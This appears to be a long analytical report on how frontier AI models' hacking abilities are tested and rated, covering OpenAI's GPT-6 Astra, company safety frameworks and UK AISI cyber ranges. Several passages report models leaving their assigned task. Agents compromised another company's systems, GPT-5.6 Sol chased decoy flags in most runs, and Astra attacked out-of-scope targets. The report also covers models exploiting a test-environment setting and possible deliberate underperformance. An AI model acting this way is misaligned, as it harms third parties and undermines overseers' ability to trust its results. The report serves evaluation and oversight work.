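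They recommend comparing models over a wide range of budgets, giving every model the same budget at each point. This would also make the scores more informative, because the low end of the range indicates what an attacker with little money could do and the high end what a well-funded one could. AISI also wants testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. There seems to be no good objection to that, since these numbers would give an attacker almost no help.

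### When a model refuses

A refusal lowers a model's score but doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. This is the main reason to test with safeguards off. In OpenAI's tests of prompts designed to get around refusal training, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the more capable model might score lower if testers left refusal training in place.

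To avoid this, a company may test a helpful-only version, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2025. A helpful-only version may also differ from the released model in other ways. When OpenAI ran both versions of Astra on some biology tests, the helpful-only version did slightly better on one test and slightly worse on another. OpenAI compared the better result with its danger threshold, which is the cautious choice.

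If a model still refuses some questions, testers can count the refusals as failures or leave them out:

adjusted score = correct answers / (all questions − refusals)

On a biology test with 156 questions, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 48.4% with refusals counted as failures and 63.5% after adjustment. If OpenAI adjusted the score by leaving out the refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of the test. The adjusted score assumes that Astra would have done as well on those questions as on the rest. Its score without refusals could be anywhere from 48.4%, if it would have got them all wrong, to about 72%, if it would have got them all right. A model trained to refuse the most dangerous requests is unlikely to refuse a random sample of questions, and the dangerous ones may be harder. The adjustment is even less reliable for a long cyber task, because a model may refuse halfway through an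 attack that it would have failed to finish anyway.

On the Astra launch page, OpenAI dealt with refusals by Anthropic's models in two ways besides using Mythos's ExploitGym scores for Fable. It left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of some science tests because they refused most of the questions. On a health test, it let another Claude model, Opus 5, answer the questions that Fable 5.1 had refused. A dash in the table may therefore mean that a model refused the questions rather than that it was unable to answer them.

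A model might also deliberately underperform without refusing, and the score alone would not reveal it.

### Reaching the goal by leaving the task

A model can sometimes get the right answer by attacking something other than its target, which raises its score if the grader checks only the answer. OpenAI designed a test for this behavior after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents working on ExploitGym compromised another company's systems.

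OpenAI ran the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and hid a second, decoy flag in the surrounding infrastructure, outside the authorised target. Reaching the decoy took about as much effort as some of the easier ExploitGym tasks, so a model could not reach it by accident. The production safeguards did not intervene. OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoy in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

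Sol's figure varies between OpenAI's documents, while Astra's is zero in all of them. The system card gives Sol 55.4% and the launch page gives it 48.2%, and Sol reached 59.6% on a slightly updated version of the test later in September. On the updated version, Sol captured the decoy flag in 53.0% of runs and solved the assigned task in 0.3%. A grader that accepted either flag would have given Sol about 53% instead of 0.3%. Astra solved the assigned task more often, in 1.3% of runs, but the same grader would have ranked it far behind Sol.

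Astra's zero is encouraging, but the test was narrow, with only two planted services. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on decoys like these, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra also often reasoned about whether the task was intentionally impossible, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently.

AISI simulated hard cyber challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. The system card reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, including simulated open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. This suggests that testers can avoid many such runs by clearly stating the limits of a task. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected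 its behaviour.

A model's score depends on how testers count runs in which it takes a shortcut instead of solving the task properly. Suppose a model makes 100 runs, solves the task properly in 10, takes a shortcut in 50 and fails in 40. Counting the shortcuts as successes gives a score of 60%. Discarding those runs gives 10 out of 50, or 20%, and counting them as failures gives 10%. Counting them as failures best measures how often the model did what the testers asked, and OpenAI scores ExploitGym this way.

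The 10% may still underestimate the model's ability, because a model that stops after finding a shortcut might have solved the task properly if it had kept trying. The shortcut may itself have required serious hacking. Testers should therefore report, alongside the score, the share of runs in which the model went outside the task and what it broke into. Readers worried about misuse would want to know about the break-in, and those deciding whether to give the model access to a company network would want to know that it broke in without being asked.

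Removing the shortcuts beforehand is better still, which is partly why OpenAI used the offline version of ExploitGym. Testers can also give a model an advantage by mistake, as with the setup error on Zero Energy that Thesis9 mentions. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, some early versions of Astra worked out how many of the five options were correct from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". OpenAI noticed this by reading transcripts of the runs and would not have seen it in the scores, since the released model got 0% on that test.

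## How do companies turn test results into a risk level?

Most large AI developers have a safety framework, a published document that defines danger levels in advance and the stronger safeguards each one requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon. Companies use these frameworks to decide, from imprecise test results, whether and how to release a model.

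### From a threshold to a safeguard

A company first defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. It then chooses tests that serve as proxies for that ability, judges from the results whether the model has crossed the threshold, and applies the matching safeguards if it has. Because the company sets the threshold and safeguards in advance, it commits to a response before it knows which model will trigger it or how much a delay will cost.

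According to the Frontier Model Forum, a company usually defines a threshold by starting from an attack it wants to prevent. It splits the attack into stages and looks for those where attackers now get stuck, since a model's help would matter most there. The Forum found that most cyber thresholds cover either a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or a model that carries out whole attacks on its own. Frameworks generally don't discuss how a model could help highly skilled, well-funded groups. The Forum thinks these groups may gain less from a model at first but can also do the most damage, so the omission is a little odd.

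Companies can't test a model by having it attack a real power grid, so they use substitutes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses CyBench's puzzles to estimate how much a model could help human attackers, and 32 more realistic environments to estimate how well it could attack autonomously. The environments are a fairly close substitute because the model has to attack them by itself. The puzzles are a looser substitute because they show what the model can do alone, while a novice might not know what to ask it or what to do with the answer.

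Judging the results is the least settled part of the assessment. The Forum advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence because one test is unlikely to determine the risk level. However, it acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

Amazon's assessment of its Nova 2.0 Lite model shows the whole process. Krishna and colleagues began with automated tests, on which Nova scored above 85% for general security knowledge and solved more of CyBench's easy puzzles than its predecessors. Expert testers then tried it on practice networks from Hack The Box, a security training company. They first let it work alone, then gave it more context where it had failed, and finally worked alongside it. They concluded that Nova would not give moderately skilled attackers material help in finding and exploiting new, high-value flaws, so it stayed below Amazon's threshold. Krishna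 and colleagues don't say how much help would have been material. The closest they come to a number is a marginal improvement in cloud security testing, "within 10% of human baseline", which is hard to interpret.

The required safeguards depend on the level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. This makes sense especially for hacking, because a model that is good at breaking into systems could do harm from inside the company's own network. But OpenAI can only test a model that already exists, so some development will always happen before anyone knows that the stricter rule applies.

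### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI names two ways of doing this. The model could automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or it could automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". (A hardened system is one that its owners have configured to resist attack, for instance by keeping it patched and switching off features it doesn't need.)

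A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can develop "functional zero-day exploits", covering "all severity levels", for "many hardened real-world critical systems", and do so "without human intervention".
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person has given it only a broad goal.

The High level is largely about volume. A model could reach it by doing what competent attackers already do, including exploiting publicly known flaws, as long as it allowed fewer people to do the work. To meet the first condition for Critical, a model has to find unknown flaws, called zero-days, in well-secured systems. Patching quickly is a good defence against much of what a High model can do, but it doesn't protect against zero-days because no patch exists for them yet.

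OpenAI's first High rating in cyber followed a steep rise in capture-the-flag scores. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. These scores are directly comparable only if both models attempted the same puzzles. OpenAI expected the trend to continue, and in December it announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026 it deployed the first model that it said it "treated as High", which is a slightly weaker claim than saying the model had reached High.

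A capture-the-flag score could not have established the rating by itself, because the puzzles contain planted flaws, while the definition concerns real operations and flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI also used CVE-Bench, which covers known flaws in real software but not the hardened targets. Tests like these are better for ruling out a risk level than for establishing one. A model that fails three in four puzzles is unlikely to be able to automate a real intrusion, so OpenAI could be fairly confident that GPT-5 had not reached the level. A score of 76% gave little such reassurance, even though nobody had shown that the model with that score could do what the definition describes. Once its models had saturated both tests, OpenAI needed different evidence to decide whether a model was Critical.

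### How other companies draw the line

The table gives three other companies' thresholds. Anthropic's are from September 2026, and the other two companies' are from the Forum's January 2026 list.

| Company and level | What the model must be able to do | What the threshold turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Tier 1 | Give meaningful technical help in active operations that use known techniques, with people still needed for large ones | Help to people, skill level unstated |
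| Anthropic, Tier 2 | Conduct operations entirely by itself, develop new offensive capabilities, and adapt in order to persist | Autonomous attack |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Help to people, skill level unstated |
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help to find new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation | Help to people between novice and expert |

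Unlike these thresholds, Microsoft's highest level singles out help to experts. It covers a model that lets a well-funded expert attack hardened targets in new and effective ways, as well as one that gives a low-skilled person meaningful help with major vulnerabilities.

Amazon's threshold is the most specific about whom a model would help, giving the example of someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security. But Krishna and colleagues describe it in one place as help to a "non-expert" and in another as help to "moderately skilled actors". A model could meet one description and not the other, because it might be useful only to someone who has studied the subject. Google DeepMind's wording leaves more to interpretation. The company would have to estimate how much extra harm a model would cause to apply it literally, and most companies adopted capability thresholds to avoid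 that kind of estimate.

Anthropic's two cyber tiers are in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a California law on AI transparency. They are easy to miss because the table of thresholds in its best-known safety document, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not hacking. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes the danger that a model will lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors. That is closer to a novice threshold than anything in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

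Because the definitions differ, similar abilities can get different labels. On 1 September 2026, the day OpenAI rated Astra Critical, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers. Anthropic had seen the model complete more and more tasks autonomously but had "yet to see novel offensive capability". In one of Anthropic's tests, though, Mythos 5.1 searched fully patched open-source software for flaws, without hints about where they were, and on 17 targets it found a flaw and exploited it to hijack the program. OpenAI's first condition depends mainly on exploits of unknown flaws. Anthropic's Tier 2 also requires full autonomy and persistence, and Anthropic may use "novel" to mean new methods of attack, not just new flaws. Astra may be the stronger model, but readers can't conclude that from the labels.

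### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and immediately began applying stricter controls. It put Astra in isolated test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. It also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

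According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, automated monitors now had to check every use of Astra with tools, not only its training and evaluation. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

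The provisional rating caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was the first of its models to be rated Critical, the highest risk level in its framework. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI judged that Astra's were. It applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered higher risk. It also monitored ordinary use for unauthorised actions by the model itself, and could stop a task midway. The company expected these checks to interrupt some legitimate work.

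Astra came out on 3 September, with its advanced cyber abilities restricted to a small group of testers. Most of the changes to its development had come more than three weeks earlier, in response to the August finding. The final rating mainly affected the terms of release.

OpenAI's earlier warnings followed the same pattern. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching High in biology, and in July it released one with that rating. It gave a similar warning about cyber in December 2025, two months before the first model it treated as High in that area. There are only three cases, and OpenAI controls both the warnings and the ratings, but its warnings have so far been accurate.

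### Does the evidence fit the definition?

The most important evidence for the Critical rating came from two assessments that OpenAI's own experts supervised. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the software and common research tools, and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The experts could not contribute ideas, because OpenAI wanted to exclude the guidance people normally give an AI when looking for flaws, such as pointing it at a promising part of the code or stopping it from following a dead end.

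In the browser assessment, Astra escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It did this first against a less protected copy of the browser and then, after 41 hours in total, against the official release. In the operating-system assessment, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours. OpenAI's accounts of this second result differ slightly. Its 1 September announcement describes several flaws combined into one attack, while the system card mentions a single flaw in the finished exploit.

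The table sets the published evidence beside each phrase of the first condition.

| Phrase | Published evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Working exploits of unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system | Very well |
| "all severity levels" | Both exploits gave extensive control, but OpenAI published no breakdown by severity | Well for the most serious flaws, undocumented for the rest |
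| "many" | Two successes in the expert-led assessments, and Irregular's results on other products | Weakly |
| "hardened" | An official browser release and an operating system in a hardened configuration; Irregular saw no success on fully hardened targets | Well for two targets, otherwise doubtful |
| "real-world critical systems" | Widely deployed software, attacked in a laboratory | Depends on what "critical" means |
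| "without human intervention" | Experts gave no ideas, but asked Astra to adapt its browser exploit to the official release | Well |

The missing severity breakdown is probably unimportant. A model that can take over a hardened operating system should also be able to exploit less severe flaws, although some might be hard to exploit for reasons that have little to do with severity.

The word "many" is a bigger problem. OpenAI's experts supervised "several" long assessments on real targets, "including" the browser and the operating system, and the company published two successes. It doesn't say whether there were other targets, or how Astra did on them. Two successes would be less impressive out of eight targets than out of two. By the Wilson method, even two out of two is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 34% on similar targets.

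However, a third of the world's hardened systems would still be many systems. The definition contains no minimum success rate, so a model that usually fails might qualify if it succeeds on enough different products. Astra's ten successes on OpenAI's Sandbox Bench are some evidence of breadth, since they were spread across four of the five runtimes (programs that run other programs' code), five of the 14 file parsers and one of the three network proxies. But OpenAI doesn't rely on this software alone to keep its systems secure, so the software is a poor example of a hardened target.

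Whether the targets were "critical" depends partly on what OpenAI means by the word. It may mean only that hospitals and banks depend on browsers and operating systems. If it means the systems that control a power station or a water supply, OpenAI has published no evidence about such systems. Its plain-language summary of the rating mentions "many well-protected systems" but leaves out both "critical" and the severity levels.

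Human intervention seems to have been minimal. The experts asked Astra to adapt its browser exploit, which gave it a harder goal, but they didn't help it reach that goal. People chose the targets and supplied the source code, which an attacker might not have for a commercial product. That limits how far the result applies, but it doesn't make Astra less autonomous.

The evidence that Astra met the second condition is weaker. An end-to-end attack usually involves several systems and a goal beyond breaking in, such as stealing data. Astra did well on CyScenarioBench's long attack tasks, but Irregular ran those in controlled test environments. Meeting one condition is enough for the risk level, and OpenAI doesn't specify which one it thinks Astra met. Its expert-led assessments were designed around the first.

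The benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they appear. ExploitBench uses known flaws, so even without OpenAI's worries about contamination, a perfect score could not show that a model can find new ones. The rating therefore depends heavily on two successful assessments and on Irregular's finding of zero-days in several kinds of product. The rating was reasonable given that evidence, and the UK AI Security Institute has since backed it based on its own tests. In September, however, a sceptic who insisted on "many" could still have disagreed.

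### Who decides, and on what grounds?

Critics can object that a framework with such loose wording commits a company to very little. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members wrote many of these thresholds, concedes much of this. Companies have to use their own judgement about how much help is "significant", and there is limited consensus on what counts as good security in a target. A company that makes money by releasing models also chooses the tests, runs most of them, and decides what the results mean. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

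In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy change log that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". That threshold doesn't concern hacking, but a cyber assessment involves the same sort of judgement. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic also accepts that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and suggests that outside bodies should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

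A company can also change the framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. That may be right, but the original promise lasted only until the company changed its mind about the circumstances.

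The companies' best reply is that they can act before they are sure. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an early case, in which the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had decided that the model needed them. OpenAI did much the same with Astra on 7 August. A simple calculation shows why an exact cut-off may not matter. Let p be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, L the loss that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having if:

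p > C / L

If a loss would be 20 times the cost of acting, the company should act once the chance of that loss exceeds 5%. Debating whether the chance is 40% or 90% would not change the decision.

This answer works well when a company rates a model as dangerous, but much less well when it rates a model below the threshold. Deciding whether dangerous ability can be ruled out is itself a judgement, and a company with easy tests or a high tolerance for doubt can rule out a lot. Outsiders should therefore look hardest at below-threshold ratings, such as those Amazon gave Nova 2.0 Lite and Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's rating mattered less than it might have, because the company put extra blocks on offensive use in the public version, Fable 5.1, even though the model was only in Tier 1.

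Companies can't simply treat every model as Critical, because monitoring takes computing power and defenders would lose access to help they could use. A cautious rating also doesn't determine whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI made that judgement itself for Astra, using a standard ("sufficiently minimize") that is no more exact than "many".

The Hugging Face incident exposed a different weakness, in how OpenAI's framework covers models still in development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the model responsible was unreleased. The framework's rule about safeguards during development had never come into force because OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment.

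## What have government institutes found when they tested the models?

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves which danger level a model has reached, but two government bodies, AISI in the UK and CAISI in the US, have tested some of the same models and published the results. These results support most of the companies' claims about rising ability. They also cover whether a model can attack a whole network, not just a single program, which the companies' launch pages mostly leave out.

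The table lists how often each model completed three of AISI's cyber ranges.

| Range | Model | Results published (2026) | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 |
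| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate network, has about 20 machines on four subnets, which are sections of the network with limited connections between them. AISI's engineers deliberately added weaknesses for a model to find if it keeps looking.

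Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, averaged 22 steps, compared with the 16 that AISI reported for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 reached 22 steps only in its best run. Mythos Preview's three full runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the 32 needed to finish.

These results confirm Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview has much better cyber skills than Opus 4.6. The Last Ones can't settle its bolder claim about surpassing all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws, because the range tests a different skill and AISI's figure of 20 hours for an expert is only an estimate. AISI also wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

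GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's three completed runs at the end of April, so by that measure Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on this range had lasted less than a month. The later version of Mythos Preview then completed six of 10 runs. Anthropic used the same name for both versions, so one article may correctly report "3 of 10" for Mythos Preview and another "6 of 10".

By the summer, four closed models (ones whose weights the developer keeps private) had completed The Last Ones, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The two most reliable completed it in 6 and 7 of their 10 runs. The most capable American models reached 28.5 steps on average. If that average describes the same two models, their failed runs averaged about 22 steps. The range had become too easy to be an informative test of the strongest models only a few months after a model first completed it.

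### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. It has only seven steps but proved harder than The Last Ones, so step counts from different ranges can't be compared.

The later version of Mythos Preview finished the whole range, including the industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The version tested in April had got stuck among the office computers. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges.

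This goes beyond Anthropic's headline claim in April, which was about software flaws, not the takeover of industrial networks. It is still far from showing that a model could attack a working factory. AISI said in May that its evidence could not show how models perform "against defended enterprise systems", according to Help Net Security. It also cautioned against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure of what AI can do.

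### Zero Energy

AISI designed its next major range, Zero Energy, to test what a model could do against better security. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the NCSC helped review the security design. According to Constantin, the work took five months.

AISI's engineers tried to predict what an attacker would do and defend the network against it, rather than planting a way in. A model that succeeded must therefore have found a weakness that the designers and reviewers had missed or left open.

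*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest public summary of the design. The company splits its accounts and permissions into three zones, one each for the office, network administration and research. Staff use single sign-on, and administrators must do their most sensitive work from a dedicated computer. The network signs or encrypts internal traffic. Endpoint protection, software that monitors each machine and blocks suspicious activity, runs automatically.

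The models started on a computer connected to this network, without an account on any of the company's systems. AISI gave them only the objective of gaining administrative control of the Windows machines in the research zone, which they had to prove by recovering a secret belonging to the zone's main administrator account.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Even if that run had failed, GPT-6 Astra would have solved the range in 11 of 12 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI used for comparison, failed every time.

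| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |
| Success rate in completed runs | 100% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was about 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor and cost about 60% less. Faster servers could explain some of the time saved, but the cost fell almost as much, so unless the newer model was cheaper per token, it probably also did less work to reach the same goal. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, which would have fitted within the 100 million that AISI allows on The Last Ones.

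Because every completed run succeeded, someone who wanted one successful attack on this network could expect to pay for only one run.

AISI also noted that the models formed hypotheses about the services they faced, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned on different systems. They built or repaired their own tools when they needed to. Zorz adds that this took knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals, and that AISI had not seen such behaviour on any earlier range. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the result, since the network was new and had no official solution that could have leaked.

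The models beat the range the first time AISI used it to test them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### How much did the test conditions help the models?

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. With the safeguards on, the models might well have refused to start the attack, since GPT-6 Astra refused most cyber requests when OpenAI tested it with prompts meant to get around refusal training. An attacker can try again after a refusal, but OpenAI would also have had many hours to notice the attack through its monitoring and stop it. The result is therefore weak evidence of what someone could do with an ordinary account.

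The network also had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts or respond to an intrusion, although automated endpoint protection ran on the machines. In April, AISI had said that its future tests would include active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy only partly met that plan.

A good security team might have made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days, and even GPT-6.2 Astra's lasted most of a day. A company with staff on duty around the clock would have had many hours to notice a problem and cut off the affected machines. But GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours, and a company with no security staff working overnight could easily have missed it. It is also unknown how the models would behave if defenders were hunting them. They might slow down to avoid detection, which would make the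 attack longer and perhaps more expensive, or they might be caught.

Some of the network's protections were also weaker than a careful company's would be. AISI turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that isolates login secrets from the rest of the system, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. This could have helped the models, whose goal was to recover a login secret, but it may not have affected the routes they used. Zero Energy's machines only had software updates from before September 2026, so some holes were still open that an organisation with every update available by November would have closed.

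The most awkward problem was a mistake in the router's configuration. AISI had meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and reach the protected internal services from there, but the mistake let them reach those services directly. Because of this error, which AISI disclosed, Zero Energy is weaker evidence about whether models can get into a hardened network than about whether they can take one over from a favourable starting position.

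However, the error alone was not enough to break the network. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed every time. The work left after the first stage was evidently too hard for it, even though OpenAI had already rated it High for cyber ability. Repeating the runs with the router fixed would show how much the error mattered.

A reader could go through these limits and conclude that the test was rigged in the models' favour. That would be unfair, because several features of the range made it harder than a typical company network, or made the models look weaker than they are:

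- Real companies accumulate old, half-forgotten systems, which are often the easiest to attack. Zero Energy had none.
- It had no real users, so the models couldn't trick an employee into helping them.
- AISI thinks that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all have improved the results.

The range was also small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, without the cloud services that most organisations use to manage accounts. It's unclear whether this helped or hurt the models. A small network has less to search but also fewer places where a mistake could let an attacker in, and cloud services have different defences and weaknesses. Zero Energy is probably best seen as a well-designed network that nobody monitors. Few real organisations closely match that description, and many have some monitoring but much messier systems.

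The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) nevertheless argues that the progress of frontier models changes the calculation of risk "for all organisations", and the agency urged them to reassess their resilience. That advice reaches well beyond a single simulated network, but it doesn't depend on the details of the range. AISI's caveats are little reassurance to a company whose network is less secure than Zero Energy and that has nobody responding to alerts at night.

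### Does Zero Energy support the Critical rating?

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra that rating on 1 September and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at launch in November.

OpenAI's September evidence mostly concerned the first condition in its definition, which covers exploits for unknown flaws. Zero Energy is more relevant to the second, which covers novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. AISI's test therefore went beyond OpenAI's published evidence on the second condition.

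The test fits the definition well on novelty, because nobody had planted a route and the models did original research to find one. It fits "end-to-end" less well, because the router error let the models skip the opening stage and AISI had already connected them to the network. The goal was also narrower than the definition suggests. AISI gave no advice on how to reach it, but named the exact account whose secret the models had to recover. A real attacker might say only that they want a company's research, and leave the model to work out where it is and how to get it out unnoticed.

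Whether AISI's target was "hardened" depends on the definition. An expert agency reviewed the network's design, which most companies' networks have not had. But the network had no incident response and some standard protections were switched off, so some security specialists would not consider it hardened. Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, while AISI saw the same model succeed in every completed run. These findings don't contradict each other, because Irregular tested the model on real products, AISI tested it on a simulated network, and neither has to use the other's definition of "hardened", but they make it hard to summarise what GPT-6 Astra can break into.

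GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are perhaps the best evidence for the rating. Sol, which OpenAI rated High, never solved AISI's Zero Energy range, while the two models rated Critical solved it every time. If Sol had also solved it, the result would have been little evidence of a difference between the two levels. Three models and one range are a small sample, but a split this clean would be a surprising coincidence if the rating meant nothing.

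AISI's results therefore confirm OpenAI's claim in substance, but they can't show that the models meet every part of the definition, because success on a single network doesn't establish success against "targets" in general. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. An expert using GPT-6.2 Astra might do much better than the model alone, and so might a novice who could never have attempted the range without it.

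Confirmation for the older model, GPT-6 Astra, also came late, when AISI published its results almost three months after the model's release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, from 10 to 13 November, but readers saw the results only after the launch. Anyone deciding in September whether to believe the first Critical rating had to rely on OpenAI and the firms it worked with.

One of AISI's partners also has a commercial connection to OpenAI. SpecterOps (2026) announced on 5 November, five days before the test of GPT-6.2 Astra began, that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would offer customers security work using OpenAI's cyber models. Nothing suggests that this affected the range, and a firm that helped design a network would normally want it to withstand attack.

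### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and modify the model, and the company can't take it back. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July and updated it in August. They ran only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.

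Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that had been the best open model for hacking in June. But Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On this evidence, Kimi K3 would have given an attacker who needed a finished browser exploit little more than help with the early stages.

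Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed one of its ten runs. The model can therefore complete the test, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40% by the Wilson method. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself when someone directs it to and gives it access. AISI had reached almost the same conclusion about Mythos Preview three months earlier. Mythos Preview was much more reliable, but even with a 10% success rate, ten independent attempts would give an attacker roughly a 65% chance of at least one success.

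The two institutes also placed Kimi K3 on CAISI's combined scale of cyber ability, where it scored well behind the leading American models. That score is based only on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 completed no exploits. In a separate test, it completed a network attack that only four closed models had completed before it, so a score that included this test might have placed it somewhat higher.

UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their main safeguards switched off, and most customers can't use those versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so its scores are close to what an ordinary user could get from it. An attacker with no special access might therefore get more hacking help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

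This assessment, published just before Moonshot planned to give up control of the model, warned that the company's own protections did little to stop misuse. Unlike the Zero Energy tests, it did not check a danger rating, and it cites no claim by Moonshot about hacking that it could confirm or narrow. If a company promotes an open model as a general rival to the best closed ones, these results are a reason not to assume that it also rivals them in cyber ability.

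### How far do open models trail?

The delay between a closed model and an open one of similar ability matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them and improve its safeguards. These measures don't work reliably on an open model because users can run it on their own computers and train away its refusals. UK AISI notes that openness also has benefits, including privacy for users and easier safety research.

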